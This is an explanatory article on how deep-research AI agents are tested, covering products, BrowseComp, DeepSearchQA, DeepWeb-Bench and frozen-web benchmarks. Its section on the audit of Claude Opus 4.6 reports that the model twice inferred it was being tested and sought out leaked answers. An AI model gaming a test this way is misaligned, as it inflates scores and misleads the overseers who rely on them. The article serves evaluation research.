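# Evaluating deep-research systems: what benchmarks of AI web research and report writing can and cannot measure

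## What deep-research systems do and what can be measured

A deep-research system is an AI agent that takes a question, searches and reads the web over many steps, and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one called "deep research" in February 2025, and Google and Anthropic sell close equivalents. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), describes the intended users as people who work in finance, science, policy and engineering, as well as shoppers choosing a car or a refrigerator.

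These products share a chat window with a quicker kind of search. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends ordinary web search for questions that one or two tool calls can settle, and the Research feature for questions that need five or more. (The model makes one tool call each time it uses an outside program, such as a search engine.) The extra steps make the reports useful but also hard to grade.

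### One request from start to finish

Suppose a transport planner in a cold northern city asks whether to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric or hydrogen ones, judging by cities that have tried them. The request leaves out details such as the size of the fleet and the number of years the costs should cover. ChatGPT may ask the user for such details before it starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026. It then shows a proposed research plan, which the planner can edit. The Gemini app also offers an editable plan, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*.

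Developers can also use Google's agent through an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests automatically. But plan review is off by default there, according to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, so the agent goes straight from the request to the research. Testers therefore have to choose between editing the plan, as a careful user would, and sending the request without plan review. If they edit the plan, the agent's score partly reflects their editing.

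*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these agents, divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The model uses the user's question and any context it already has to produce a plan, which is a sequence *P* = [*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ] of subgoals. For the buses, *s*₁ might be purchase price, *s*₂ range in frost, *s*₃ the cost of chargers or hydrogen supply, and *s*₄ breakdown records. The model then writes a set of search queries *Q*ᵢ for each subgoal *s*ᵢ, based on the plan, the subgoal and the evidence *E* collected so far.

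The dependence on *E* separates deep research from older retrieval methods, which fetch a batch of passages and write from them. If the first search on frost turns up a transit agency's trial, the system can search for that agency's maintenance figures next, whereas if it finds only manufacturers' brochures, it can look for independent tests. OpenAI trained the first version of its system for this on hard browsing tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI says the model learned through this training to backtrack when necessary.

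Google estimates that its deep-research agent uses about 80 search queries and 250,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) on a typical task, and that the more thorough version, Deep Research Max, uses up to 160 queries and 900,000 tokens. The agent adjusts these numbers to the question as it works, and the user does not set them.

In an account of how its own system organises this work, Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models), a definition that the programmer Simon Willison quoted with approval. According to the news site The Decoder, the system's lead agent analyses the request, plans a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel. One subagent might look up purchase prices while another looks up winter trials.

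The system then keeps notes, because a model can hold only so much text at once. In Anthropic's design, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, according to the blogger ArthurChiao's Chinese translation of the account. The subagents condense what they have read before passing it on, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. The lead agent works from those findings and either orders more searches or moves on to the answer.

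Condensing a page into notes saves space but can drop the conditions attached to a figure. Suppose a page gives a bus's range as 300 kilometres at 20 °C, and the note includes only the 300 kilometres. The report will then contain a figure that does appear on the page but misleads a planner in a cold city, and nothing in the text will show where the condition was lost.

To write the report, the model has to select evidence, put it in order and reconcile figures that disagree. In Claude's case, a separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to locate supporting passages. TechRadar's *I tried Claude's new Research feature* describes the same order. A citation added after the writing shows that some page agrees with the sentence, but not that the sentence came from that page. This will hardly matter to the planner checking a bus price, but it might matter a good deal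 to a tester trying to find out why a report went wrong.

### The products in December 2026

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers on February 2, 2025, using a version of o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. Anthropic announced Research for Claude on April 15, 2025 (Anthropic, *Claude takes research to new places*, 2025) and later raised the maximum length of a run (Reed, *Claude's Research Feature Can Now Spend 45 Minutes Looking for Answers*). Google gave developers a research agent in December 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with two agents, Deep Research and Deep Research Max, both built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Haas and Tadepalli, *Deep Research Max*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had moved its product to GPT-5.2 (Neowin, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*). *Use research on Claude* gives Anthropic's current description of its feature.

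| Product | Model | Time for one report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research in ChatGPT | "The latest models", none named; users can pick an older one | 5 to 30 minutes (February 2026) | OpenAI; Neowin |
| Deep Research in the Gemini app | "Thinking" for everyone, "Pro" for higher-tier subscribers (January 2026) | Usually 5 to 10 minutes, longer for complex reports | Google |
| Deep Research and Deep Research Max in the Gemini API | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mostly within 20 minutes, 60 at most | Google; Haas and Tadepalli |
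| Research in Claude | None named (June 2026) | From 1 to 3 minutes; up to 45 in 2025 | Anthropic; Anthropic; Reed |

Only the third row identifies a specific model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT's regular chat has used GPT-6 Sol for most paying customers and GPT-6 Luna for the rest since October 2026. Deep research there probably runs on a GPT-6 model too, though OpenAI does not confirm it. ChatGPT also has a separate mode for longer tasks, Work, where users can select the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. It is a little unclear whether deep research belongs to that mode. OpenAI announced it for Work on September 9 in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, but the entry had disappeared by the end of October.

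As of November 2026, the documentation for Google's API still listed the agents from April, while its sample code sent follow-up questions to the newer Gemini 4 Argon. A report and the answer to a follow-up question about it can therefore come from different models. A score for "ChatGPT deep research" or "Gemini Deep Research" means little without the test date and the version tested.

### What a tester may want to know

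Once the planner has a finished report, the most obvious question is whether its answer is right. If the report gives half the true price of a hydrogen bus, good prose does not make up for the error. But a report can get every figure right and still be poor because, say, it omits the cost of a hydrogen filling station or puts the recommendation after pages of battery chemistry. Completeness and usefulness therefore have to be measured separately from accuracy.

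Support means that the page behind each citation contains the claim. It doesn't establish that the claim is correct, because a report can accurately cite a page that repeats a rumour. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that deep research might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, that it sometimes made up facts, and that it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. A true claim can also fail the support check if its link leads to a page about something else.

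Time and cost matter less to a planner who needs one report and can wait half an hour for it than to a firm that orders a thousand. Google estimates that a typical task costs $1 to $3 with Deep Research and $3 to $7 with Max, though the cost varies with how much reading the question requires. Subscriptions don't price reports individually, so it is hard to compare the cost of an app fairly with that of an API.

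Another property is repeatability, or whether a second run would give the same answer. If the planner gets "battery" on Monday and "hydrogen" on Tuesday from the same request, the disagreement is worth knowing about, but it can't be seen from either report alone. Testers can detect it only by running each task more than once.

### Why ordinary tests fit badly

Many tests of AI models use fixed questions with short answers that a program can mark against an answer key. The planner's request has no such key, because two competent consultants would organise their reports differently, rely on different trials and perhaps recommend different buses, and both reports could be good.

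Testers can avoid this problem by asking only questions that have a short, checkable answer, but then they no longer test the report. To grade the report itself, they can compare it with a reference report, which is another report on the same task used as the standard. They can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert often writes for one particular task. For the buses, it might include "gives a winter range measured in service" and "states the year of each price". A third option is a pairwise vote, in which a grader sees two reports on the same request and picks the better one. A formula such as the Bradley–Terry model then turns many votes into a ranking. All three methods still depend on someone's judgement, and the choice of method determines only whose. For example, if the expert leaves filling stations out of the rubric, a report that omits them loses no marks.

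The length of the reports also makes them hard to evaluate. Even a modest test, with 100 requests, five systems and 40 cited claims per report, would require 20,000 comparisons between a sentence and a web page. Those comparisons would check only the citations, not whether the reports are useful. Testers therefore often use an automated judge, a language model that grades another system's output. This makes large tests practical, but the judge can also make mistakes, so its grades need to be checked against those of people.

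The web also changes between one system's test and the next. A transit agency may publish new breakdown figures, or a newspaper may put an article behind a paywall. Some testers therefore use a frozen corpus, a fixed collection of saved pages that every system searches. This makes the comparison fairer and easier to repeat, but it no longer tests how well a product finds things on the live web. Searching the live web can also lead to contamination, which happens when test questions or answers reach a system through its training data or its searches. When OpenAI tested its new system on GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants, it found that the answers had leaked widely online and blocked several websites to keep the model from reading them.

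Finally, the vendor shows only part of what happens inside the system. Each model runs within a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. In Claude, the scaffold includes the lead agent's memory and the citation step. Two products could share a model and still differ a great deal because of their scaffolds. A tester who sees only the finished report cannot easily tell whether a missing filling station was absent from the plan, never turned up in the searches, or got lost in the notes. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often judge a plan by the accuracy of the final answer, which makes planning failures hard to diagnose.

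ChatGPT does keep an activity history of how the research progressed, and Google's API can stream summaries of the agent's intermediate reasoning, but only if the developer turns them on. Neither is a full record. The situation is not much better in a neighbouring field, that of agents that carry out scientific research and may write up the results as papers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that someone else would need to reproduce a run. (A seed is the starting number that fixes a program's random choices; a trace is the log of what it did.)

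An API helps with some of this because a tester can send the same request fifty times and store every result, but some products have no API and others cap how many reports an account may request. The system behind an API may also differ from the one in the app. Haas and Tadepalli write that developers get the same research infrastructure as the Gemini app, but in the app the user also picks a model and sees a plan before the work begins. A tester who uses the API at its default settings is therefore testing a slightly different system from the one the planner would use.

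## BrowseComp: questions with one short answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, avoids the difficulty of grading reports by asking for short answers. An agent can answer each of its 1,266 questions in a word or two, but only after a long search of the web. The question writers started with a fact and wrote a question that led to it indirectly, so that the answer would be hard to find but easy to check.

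### A question written backwards

This example is invented, because reprinting a real question would help spread it across the web, where later agents could find it. The question writer starts from a page about a minor architect, picks three details, and asks: "A tram depot in a northern European port burned down in the 1920s. The architect who rebuilt it had earlier designed a school for deaf children, and one of his sons won an Olympic medal in rowing. What was the architect's surname?"

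No website lists depot architects with athletic sons, and typing the whole question into a search engine would probably bring up pages about trams. The agent has to choose a clue to start from. Olympic rowing medallists are a better starting point than depot fires, because complete lists of medallists exist and many of their biographies mention a parent's occupation, while reports of depot fires are scattered through local newspapers in several languages. Starting with the medallists, the agent might find five or six architects' sons and can then look up what each father built. Anyone who already has the surname can confirm it in a few minutes.

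But a writer who works backwards can't be sure that this architect is the only person who fits the clues. If a second architect in another port also fits, an agent that finds him will get no credit.

Grading these answers is far easier than deciding whether a report is good, because the judge only has to check whether two short answers match. Testers usually use an automated judge, which allows for variant spellings. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the newer Claude Opus 5.

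### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In 2025, the questions were hard for every system. OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5% and its o3 model 49.7%, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results. ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI product, reached 68.9% that year.

Newer models have surpassed those scores. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 91.5% for that model, against 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of agents do slightly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 93.6% for ten copies of the model working together in a pre-release configuration. Steel.dev's leaderboard, which notes how each laboratory ran the test, lists two other team results above 92%.

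| System | Score | Set-up | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 51.5% | Research product | 2025 | Wizwand |
| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Research product | 2025 | Wizwand |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent | July 2026 | OpenAI; Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents | July 2026 | Steel.dev |
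| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Several agents | June 2026 | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.6% | Ten agents | July 2026 | Anthropic |

The differences shown in the set-up column affect scores a good deal. According to Steel.dev's notes, Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 78.6% when the scaffold discarded old context and 69.0% when it condensed that context instead. The search engine also affects scores. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers and several search budgets. Its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns, scored 89.0%, a little below Anthropic's own figure for the same model.

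These runs can also be much longer than those in ordinary use. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens per question, about 40 times the input that Google estimates for a typical deep-research task. Most questions probably need far fewer. Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 left much of its token limit unused on most questions, but that a higher limit helped substantially on the hardest ones.

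### What is left to measure above 90%

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is 0.7 points, or about nine questions. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.8 points when *p* is 0.91 and *n* is 1,266. If OpenAI had written a different 1,266 questions of the same kind, either score could easily have been a point and a half higher or lower. The order of the top few systems is therefore very weak evidence of which is better.

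GPT-6 Astra still misses about 108 questions. Some of these must be very hard, but others may be faulty, either because a second answer fits the clues or because the page with the evidence has disappeared since 2025. Until someone checks how many are faulty, nobody knows what a perfect agent would score, and it may well be less than 100%.

Systems still differ in speed and in how many tokens they use. In Anthropic's test, the ten-agent team worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a 10-million-token limit, but it used more tokens. Steel.dev notes that Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens. BrowseComp can also still measure the progress of smaller models. AREX-2, a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with only 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 84.0% in September 2026. That is slightly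 more than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models available, had scored in February.

Anthropic seems to have stopped reporting BrowseComp results. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no BrowseComp section. Under agentic search, it covers only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and DRACO, which grades whole reports.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

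A correct answer doesn't show how the agent obtained it. In March 2026 Anthropic published an audit of how Claude Opus 4.6 had arrived at its BrowseComp answers. The audit found 11 cases in the multi-agent runs in which the answer came from leaked benchmark material. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, in most of these cases the agent came across papers and blog posts in which researchers had discussed the questions while it was searching. In two cases, however, the model inferred that it was taking a test and went on to obtain the answers.

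In both kinds of case, contamination came through search, which can happen partway through a question even if the model's training data were clean. The two unusual cases are more worrying than the ordinary leaks because the agent sought out the answers instead of coming across them by chance. Testers can block pages known to contain the answers, but they will find it harder to predict what a capable agent will do once it suspects it is being tested.

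Anthropic then corrected the scores. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two changes:

| Set-up | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 stayed correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Each correction lowered the score by three questions out of 1,266, or about a quarter of a point. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would still have fallen by less than one point. It fell by less because the model answered most of those questions legitimately on a second attempt. The single agent got no second attempt and might also have recovered some of its three answers, so the two corrections are not quite equivalent.

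Readers could not have detected the problem from the original score, because a surname copied from a leak looks the same as one found through research. Only the logs, which record the agent's searches and the pages it opened, revealed it. Even with the logs, Anthropic's first detection software had missed these cases, and a better version might find more cases. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring of its single-agent configurations.

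The same audit lowered the scores of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a little further. Anthropic reports that the model's single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% and its multi-agent score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Only five of the 11 flagged multi-agent answers stayed correct on the second run. A leak helps a weaker model more, since it couldn't have answered as many questions otherwise.

Only about nine questions now separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5, so 11 leaked answers would be enough to reverse their order. A handful of leaked answers could not have changed the order of earlier systems that scored 52% and 69%. Anthropic has since published a list of sites that it blocks during BrowseComp runs. Testers can also replace the live web with a saved copy, as the later benchmark BrowseComp-Plus does. Someone testing a finished product through its app can't do either, because they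 can't control what the agent searches. They also don't see a full log.

### The case for short answers, and against

There is still a strong case for short answers. Two graders with the same answer key will almost always agree, which may not be true of two experts judging a report. Grading is also faster. Marking five systems on all of BrowseComp takes 6,330 comparisons, but comparing two short phrases is far quicker than checking a cited sentence against a web page. Because the questions stay the same, testers can also compare scores from 2025 and 2026 if the set-ups are similar enough.

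Finding one fact is weak evidence that a system can write a good report. The transport planner deciding between battery and hydrogen buses, for example, needs costs and breakdown rates from several cities, an explanation of why they differ, and a warning where the evidence is thin. A BrowseComp question has one answer and its clues agree, so an agent never has to weigh two good sources against each other, and it gets no credit for saying that the evidence doesn't exist.

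Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe the difference by how agents fail. They compiled a list of errors by hand from a sample of agents' logs, then had an automated judge sort errors on a larger scale. In fact-finding, agents stop too early, rely on search-result snippets without opening the pages, or ignore useful evidence they have already retrieved. In report writing, they overlook contradictions between sources, fill gaps with unsupported claims, or stray from the request.

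The division partly reflects the researchers' choice to use a separate list of errors for each kind of task. An agent writing a report can also stop searching too early. This overlap is the best argument for BrowseComp's relevance, because a system that can't find an obscure page will sometimes leave information out of its reports. A low score is therefore a good reason to worry about a system's reports, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they are sound, since none of the three report-writing errors would lower it.

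### DeepSearchQA: asking for a complete list

A benchmark can partly meet the objection by keeping the answer key but requiring more than one item. *DeepSearchQA*, from Google (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and most of the prompts require a complete list. One is to list every country with one to two million people that also meets set levels of life expectancy and measles immunisation in the World Bank's 2023 data. Fixing the year and the source keeps the correct answer from changing.

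On a BrowseComp question, an agent can stop once it has a name that fits every clue. An agent compiling a list has no such stopping point, so it has to judge whether the next search would find another country or only waste time. A report writer looking for bus trials has to make the same judgement.

To grade a list, Gupta and colleagues compare the set of submitted items, *S*, with the set of correct items, *G*. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, *P* = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|. Recall is the share of correct items that the agent found, *R* = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|. The F1 score combines the two:

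F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose ten cities have tried hydrogen buses and an agent lists 12 cities, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. An agent that lists 40 cities to include all ten has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.25, so its F1 drops to 0.4.

In the first results, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent led with an average F1 of 81.9%, ahead of GPT-5 Pro at 79.0%. But the Gemini agent's lists matched the answer key exactly on only 66.1% of the prompts. A user who needed a complete list with no wrong items would not have got one on about a third of the prompts, which is hard to see from the F1 score alone.

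The gap has since narrowed. In Anthropic's own test in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of 91.3% as a single agent. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5 by June. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, had measured the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 40.2%, but with a different set-up, so the newer model can't be credited with the whole increase. Scores reached 90% sooner on DeepSearchQA than on BrowseComp, where it took more than a year.

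Asking for a list makes the test more like research, but it still doesn't test writing or most of the judgement that research requires. Every item counts equally, so missing the most important bus trial lowers the score no more than missing a minor one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that grading only the final list can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

### DeepWeb-Bench: asking for a figure that no page contains

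Another response is to ask for numbers that the agent has to work out. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks. Each is a table with eight companies or similar entities as rows and eight questions as columns, which makes 6,400 cells in total. One column asks for a figure that a primary document states outright. Four require a calculation from several figures, two require a projection or a hypothetical case, and one tests what the agent does when sources conflict or no reliable figure exists. When no reliable figure exists, the agent earns full marks for answering "not available" with a reason and none for giving a precise number.

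An automated judge gives each cell 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models, at 33.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.8%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came last at 16.8%. On BrowseComp, Steel.dev lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Kimi K2.6, working as a team of agents, at 86.3%. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that is excellent at finding facts can evidently still be poor at working with them.

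Xie and colleagues conclude that finding information is no longer the main obstacle. Two annotators classified 500 failed cells and attributed only 12–14% to not finding an available source. Among the four strongest models, the most common error was miscalculating after finding the right inputs (31%). Among the other five, it was giving a precise number when the evidence supported only a range or nothing at all (38%).

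That conclusion may be a little too strong. Even in the column that required only looking up a published figure, the models averaged 32.8%, not far above the 26.1% for calculations. Either they often found the right document and misread it, or searching was a bigger problem than the classification suggests. Agents also worked under tight limits of 200 tool calls and 30 minutes for 64 cells, or about three calls and 28 seconds per cell, and any cell left empty scored zero. None of the nine models is newer than April 2026, so the scores don't show which models lead now.

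GPT-5.5, which came first, was also the judge. People who regraded 200 cells largely agreed with its grades (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This makes strong favouritism unlikely but doesn't rule out a small advantage, and GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.5 points.

Answers that have to be calculated are also harder to check than a surname. One cell should contain the gross profit that the Chinese carmaker BYD earns per vehicle. The correct method multiplies the car division's revenue, 602 billion yuan, by its gross margin of 20.2% and divides by 4.27 million deliveries, which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three figures but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. That gives about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high. But Xie and colleagues describe the model's result as 34% below the reference. Either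 the model made another mistake that they don't mention, or they made one themselves.

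## BrowseComp-Plus and FutureSearch's benchmark: testing on a saved copy of the web

The tests described so far send agents to the live web, so a score depends on the date as well as on the agent. It also depends on the search engine, and you can't tell from a wrong answer whether the engine failed to return the right page, or the model searched badly or misread what it found. Some researchers deal with both problems by giving every agent the same saved set of web pages to search.

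### How quickly pages change

For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), researchers ran about 8,000 searches, recorded the top pages, and fetched them again at intervals of up to a week. They estimated that half the pages would differ from the recorded version after 22 days for questions with timeless answers, and after 3 hours for fast-moving subjects. The 22-day figure is extrapolated from one week of data. Both figures exaggerate the problem, because any edit to the main text counted as a change, even a corrected spelling.

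*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) made a more direct check by repeating recorded requests to online services that agents use as tools. Only 33% of the results were identical. Services for software developers gave the same result 90% of the time, but searches of scholarly and government sources did so only 19–25% of the time. A delay between two tests would therefore distort scores more on some subjects than on others, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

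### How BrowseComp-Plus works

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned BrowseComp into a test that needs no live web. OpenAI had published BrowseComp's questions and answers but not the pages that link each question to its answer, so Chen and colleagues had to find them. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and told it to find a page supporting each clue. For the invented question about the tram-depot architect, o3 would have to return evidence about the fire, the school and the son who rowed.

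Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that supported each clue, and when o3's pages didn't contain enough evidence, they searched for at least 20 minutes for better ones. The researchers kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. o3 had produced no usable evidence for 124, and another 137 relied on at least one page that the researchers could not download. The students rejected the other 175, mostly because they could not find enough evidence.

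A corpus that held only the right pages would make searching too easy. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each of these, and saved up to 100 results per search. Many of these pages are near-matches, such as an article about a different depot fire. The corpus has 100,195 documents, and the average question has about six pages of evidence and 76 misleading ones. Nobody read every document, so a few of the "misleading" pages may contain real evidence.

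BrowseComp-Plus leaves out a third of BrowseComp's questions, including those for which o3 could find no evidence even when given the answer. This probably made the test easier, so scores on the two benchmarks are not interchangeable.

### The same agent with a better retriever

A retriever is the part of a search engine that picks documents for a query. Chen and colleagues tried several, including BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, so a search for "tram depot fire" can find a page about a streetcar shed that burned down. With either retriever, the agent got five results per search and saw only the first 512 tokens of each.

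The models in the table date from 2025, so the differences within each row matter more now than the scores themselves.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with BM25 | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
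| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's, and most models needed one or two fewer searches. Someone who tested Opus 4 only with BM25 would have blamed the model for many failures that a better retriever prevents. Even with a fixed corpus, the ranking of models depends on the retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Opus 4 with BM25 but loses to it by more than seven points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

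Chen and colleagues also removed the need to search by giving GPT-4.1 all the documents labelled as evidence. It then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. In the first version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), Qwen3-32B, a much weaker searcher, reached 83.3% in the same test. The gap between the two models was 25 points when they searched with the better retriever and 10 points when neither had to search.

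BrowseComp-Plus takes GPT-4.1's score of 93.5% when given the documents to show what a perfect retriever would achieve. But even with a perfect retriever, the model would still have to choose a clue to start from, write queries and decide when to stop. The 58-point gap between that score and the 35.4% it reached by searching therefore reflects everything involved in finding the evidence, not just the search engine. Some of the gap comes from showing the model only short previews, since it reached 43.6% when it could also open whole documents.

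Testers can keep leaked answers out of a frozen corpus, but a model may still remember them from training. GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions correctly without search, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included BrowseComp. On *LiveBrowseComp*, a newer test in the same style, every agent scored under 2% without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. The drop is a reason to suspect that memory contributes a good deal to BrowseComp scores, though the new questions may simply be harder.

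### Higher scores and larger collections

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus are now close to the ceiling. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 with three scaffolds on the same index of the corpus. The model scored 84.7% with Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.5% with OpenResearcher and 94.9% with their own scaffold, CORE, which re-ranks the results and shows the model short snippets instead of long passages. On the live web, it would be very hard to prove that a ten-point difference came from the scaffold.

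These high scores depend partly on the small corpus. Vuong and colleagues also tested 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions on 553 million documents, and GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 68.4%. That is a large drop, even allowing for a standard error of about six points and a non-random sample of questions. Similarly, the older GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search, ten points less than with the better retriever on the saved pages.

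Chen and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size in 2025 by adding millions of general web pages. They concluded that the larger corpus didn't change the ranking of retrievers or agents, but they tried only two weak models. They describe the new corpus as ten times larger, although its 9.77 million documents are nearly 100 times the original number.

### FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench

BrowseComp-Plus uses BrowseComp's puzzles, which few people would ask in real life. FutureSearch, a company that does AI-assisted research for clients, built a frozen test from more ordinary work. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes this benchmark, which is different from the similarly named DeepResearch Bench. Of its 89 tasks, about 40% came from client work, about a quarter require the agent to reproduce the findings of published research while the software blocks the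 original, and the company invented the rest.

| Task type | Tasks | What the agent must return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | 18 | A published figure from a reliable source | Right or wrong |
| Find Dataset | 12 | Links to the data that answer a question | Recall |
| Validate Claim | 12 | The probability that a claim is true | Closeness to an analyst's estimate |
| Find Original Source | 11 | The page where a claim first appeared | Right or wrong |
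| Derive Number | 10 | A figure worked out from several others | Right or wrong |
| Populate Reference Class | 10 | A list of everything that fits a description | Recall or F1 |
| Gather Evidence | 9 | The main evidence on a question | Recall |
| Compile Dataset | 7 | A table with given columns | Recall or F1 |

Validate Claim comes closest to the judgement that a report requires. If the analyst gives a claim probability *h* and the agent gives it *a*, the agent scores

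1 − |*a* − *h*| / max(*h*, 1 − *h*)

For example, if the analyst's estimate is 10% and the agent's is 30%, the agent scores 0.78. This rule is rather generous, since an agent that always answered 50% would score at least 0.5 on every claim. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would also penalise an agent for having better judgement than the analyst.

### How RetroSearch works

FutureSearch calls its saved copy of the web RetroSearch. Before testing, the company's software searched for background on each task, used what it found to write more specific searches, and repeated the process. It saved the pages from all the searches. The median Validate Claim task has about 10,000 saved pages, and the median Gather Evidence task has about 111,000.

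During a test, RetroSearch handles each query as follows:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It looks up each result in the saved collection and in other web archives.
3. It drops every result for which it has no saved page.
4. A small language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
5. The agent receives the remaining results in Google's usual format.

RetroSearch uses saved pages but ranks them by live Google results. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the live ranking could leak information about which pages have become important since the crawl, though they expect the effect to be minimal. The gradual growth of newer pages in Google's results may matter more. RetroSearch will have to drop more of these pages over time, so an agent tested in 2027 may get fewer results for a query than one tested in 2025. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this because its retrievers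 search only the saved documents.

### How closely frozen and live scores agree

Bosse and colleagues tested 11 model configurations both on the live web and with RetroSearch, running each task twice. Nine of the 11 scored lower on the saved pages, and the average difference across all 11 was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The live-web and saved-page scores have a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order.

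Much of that agreement comes from the wide gap between strong and weak models. Near the top, the order changed. o3 led on the live web with 0.51, but on the saved pages it tied at 0.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come fourth on the live web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking fell from third place (0.48) to fifth (0.39). With only 89 tasks, some of this is probably chance. RetroSearch is evidently useful for separating good research agents from poor ones, but less reliable for ranking the good ones.

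*DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers some further support for testing on a saved copy of the web. It provides a fixed search service built on two large public collections of web pages, and research systems performed about as well with it as with commercial search services.

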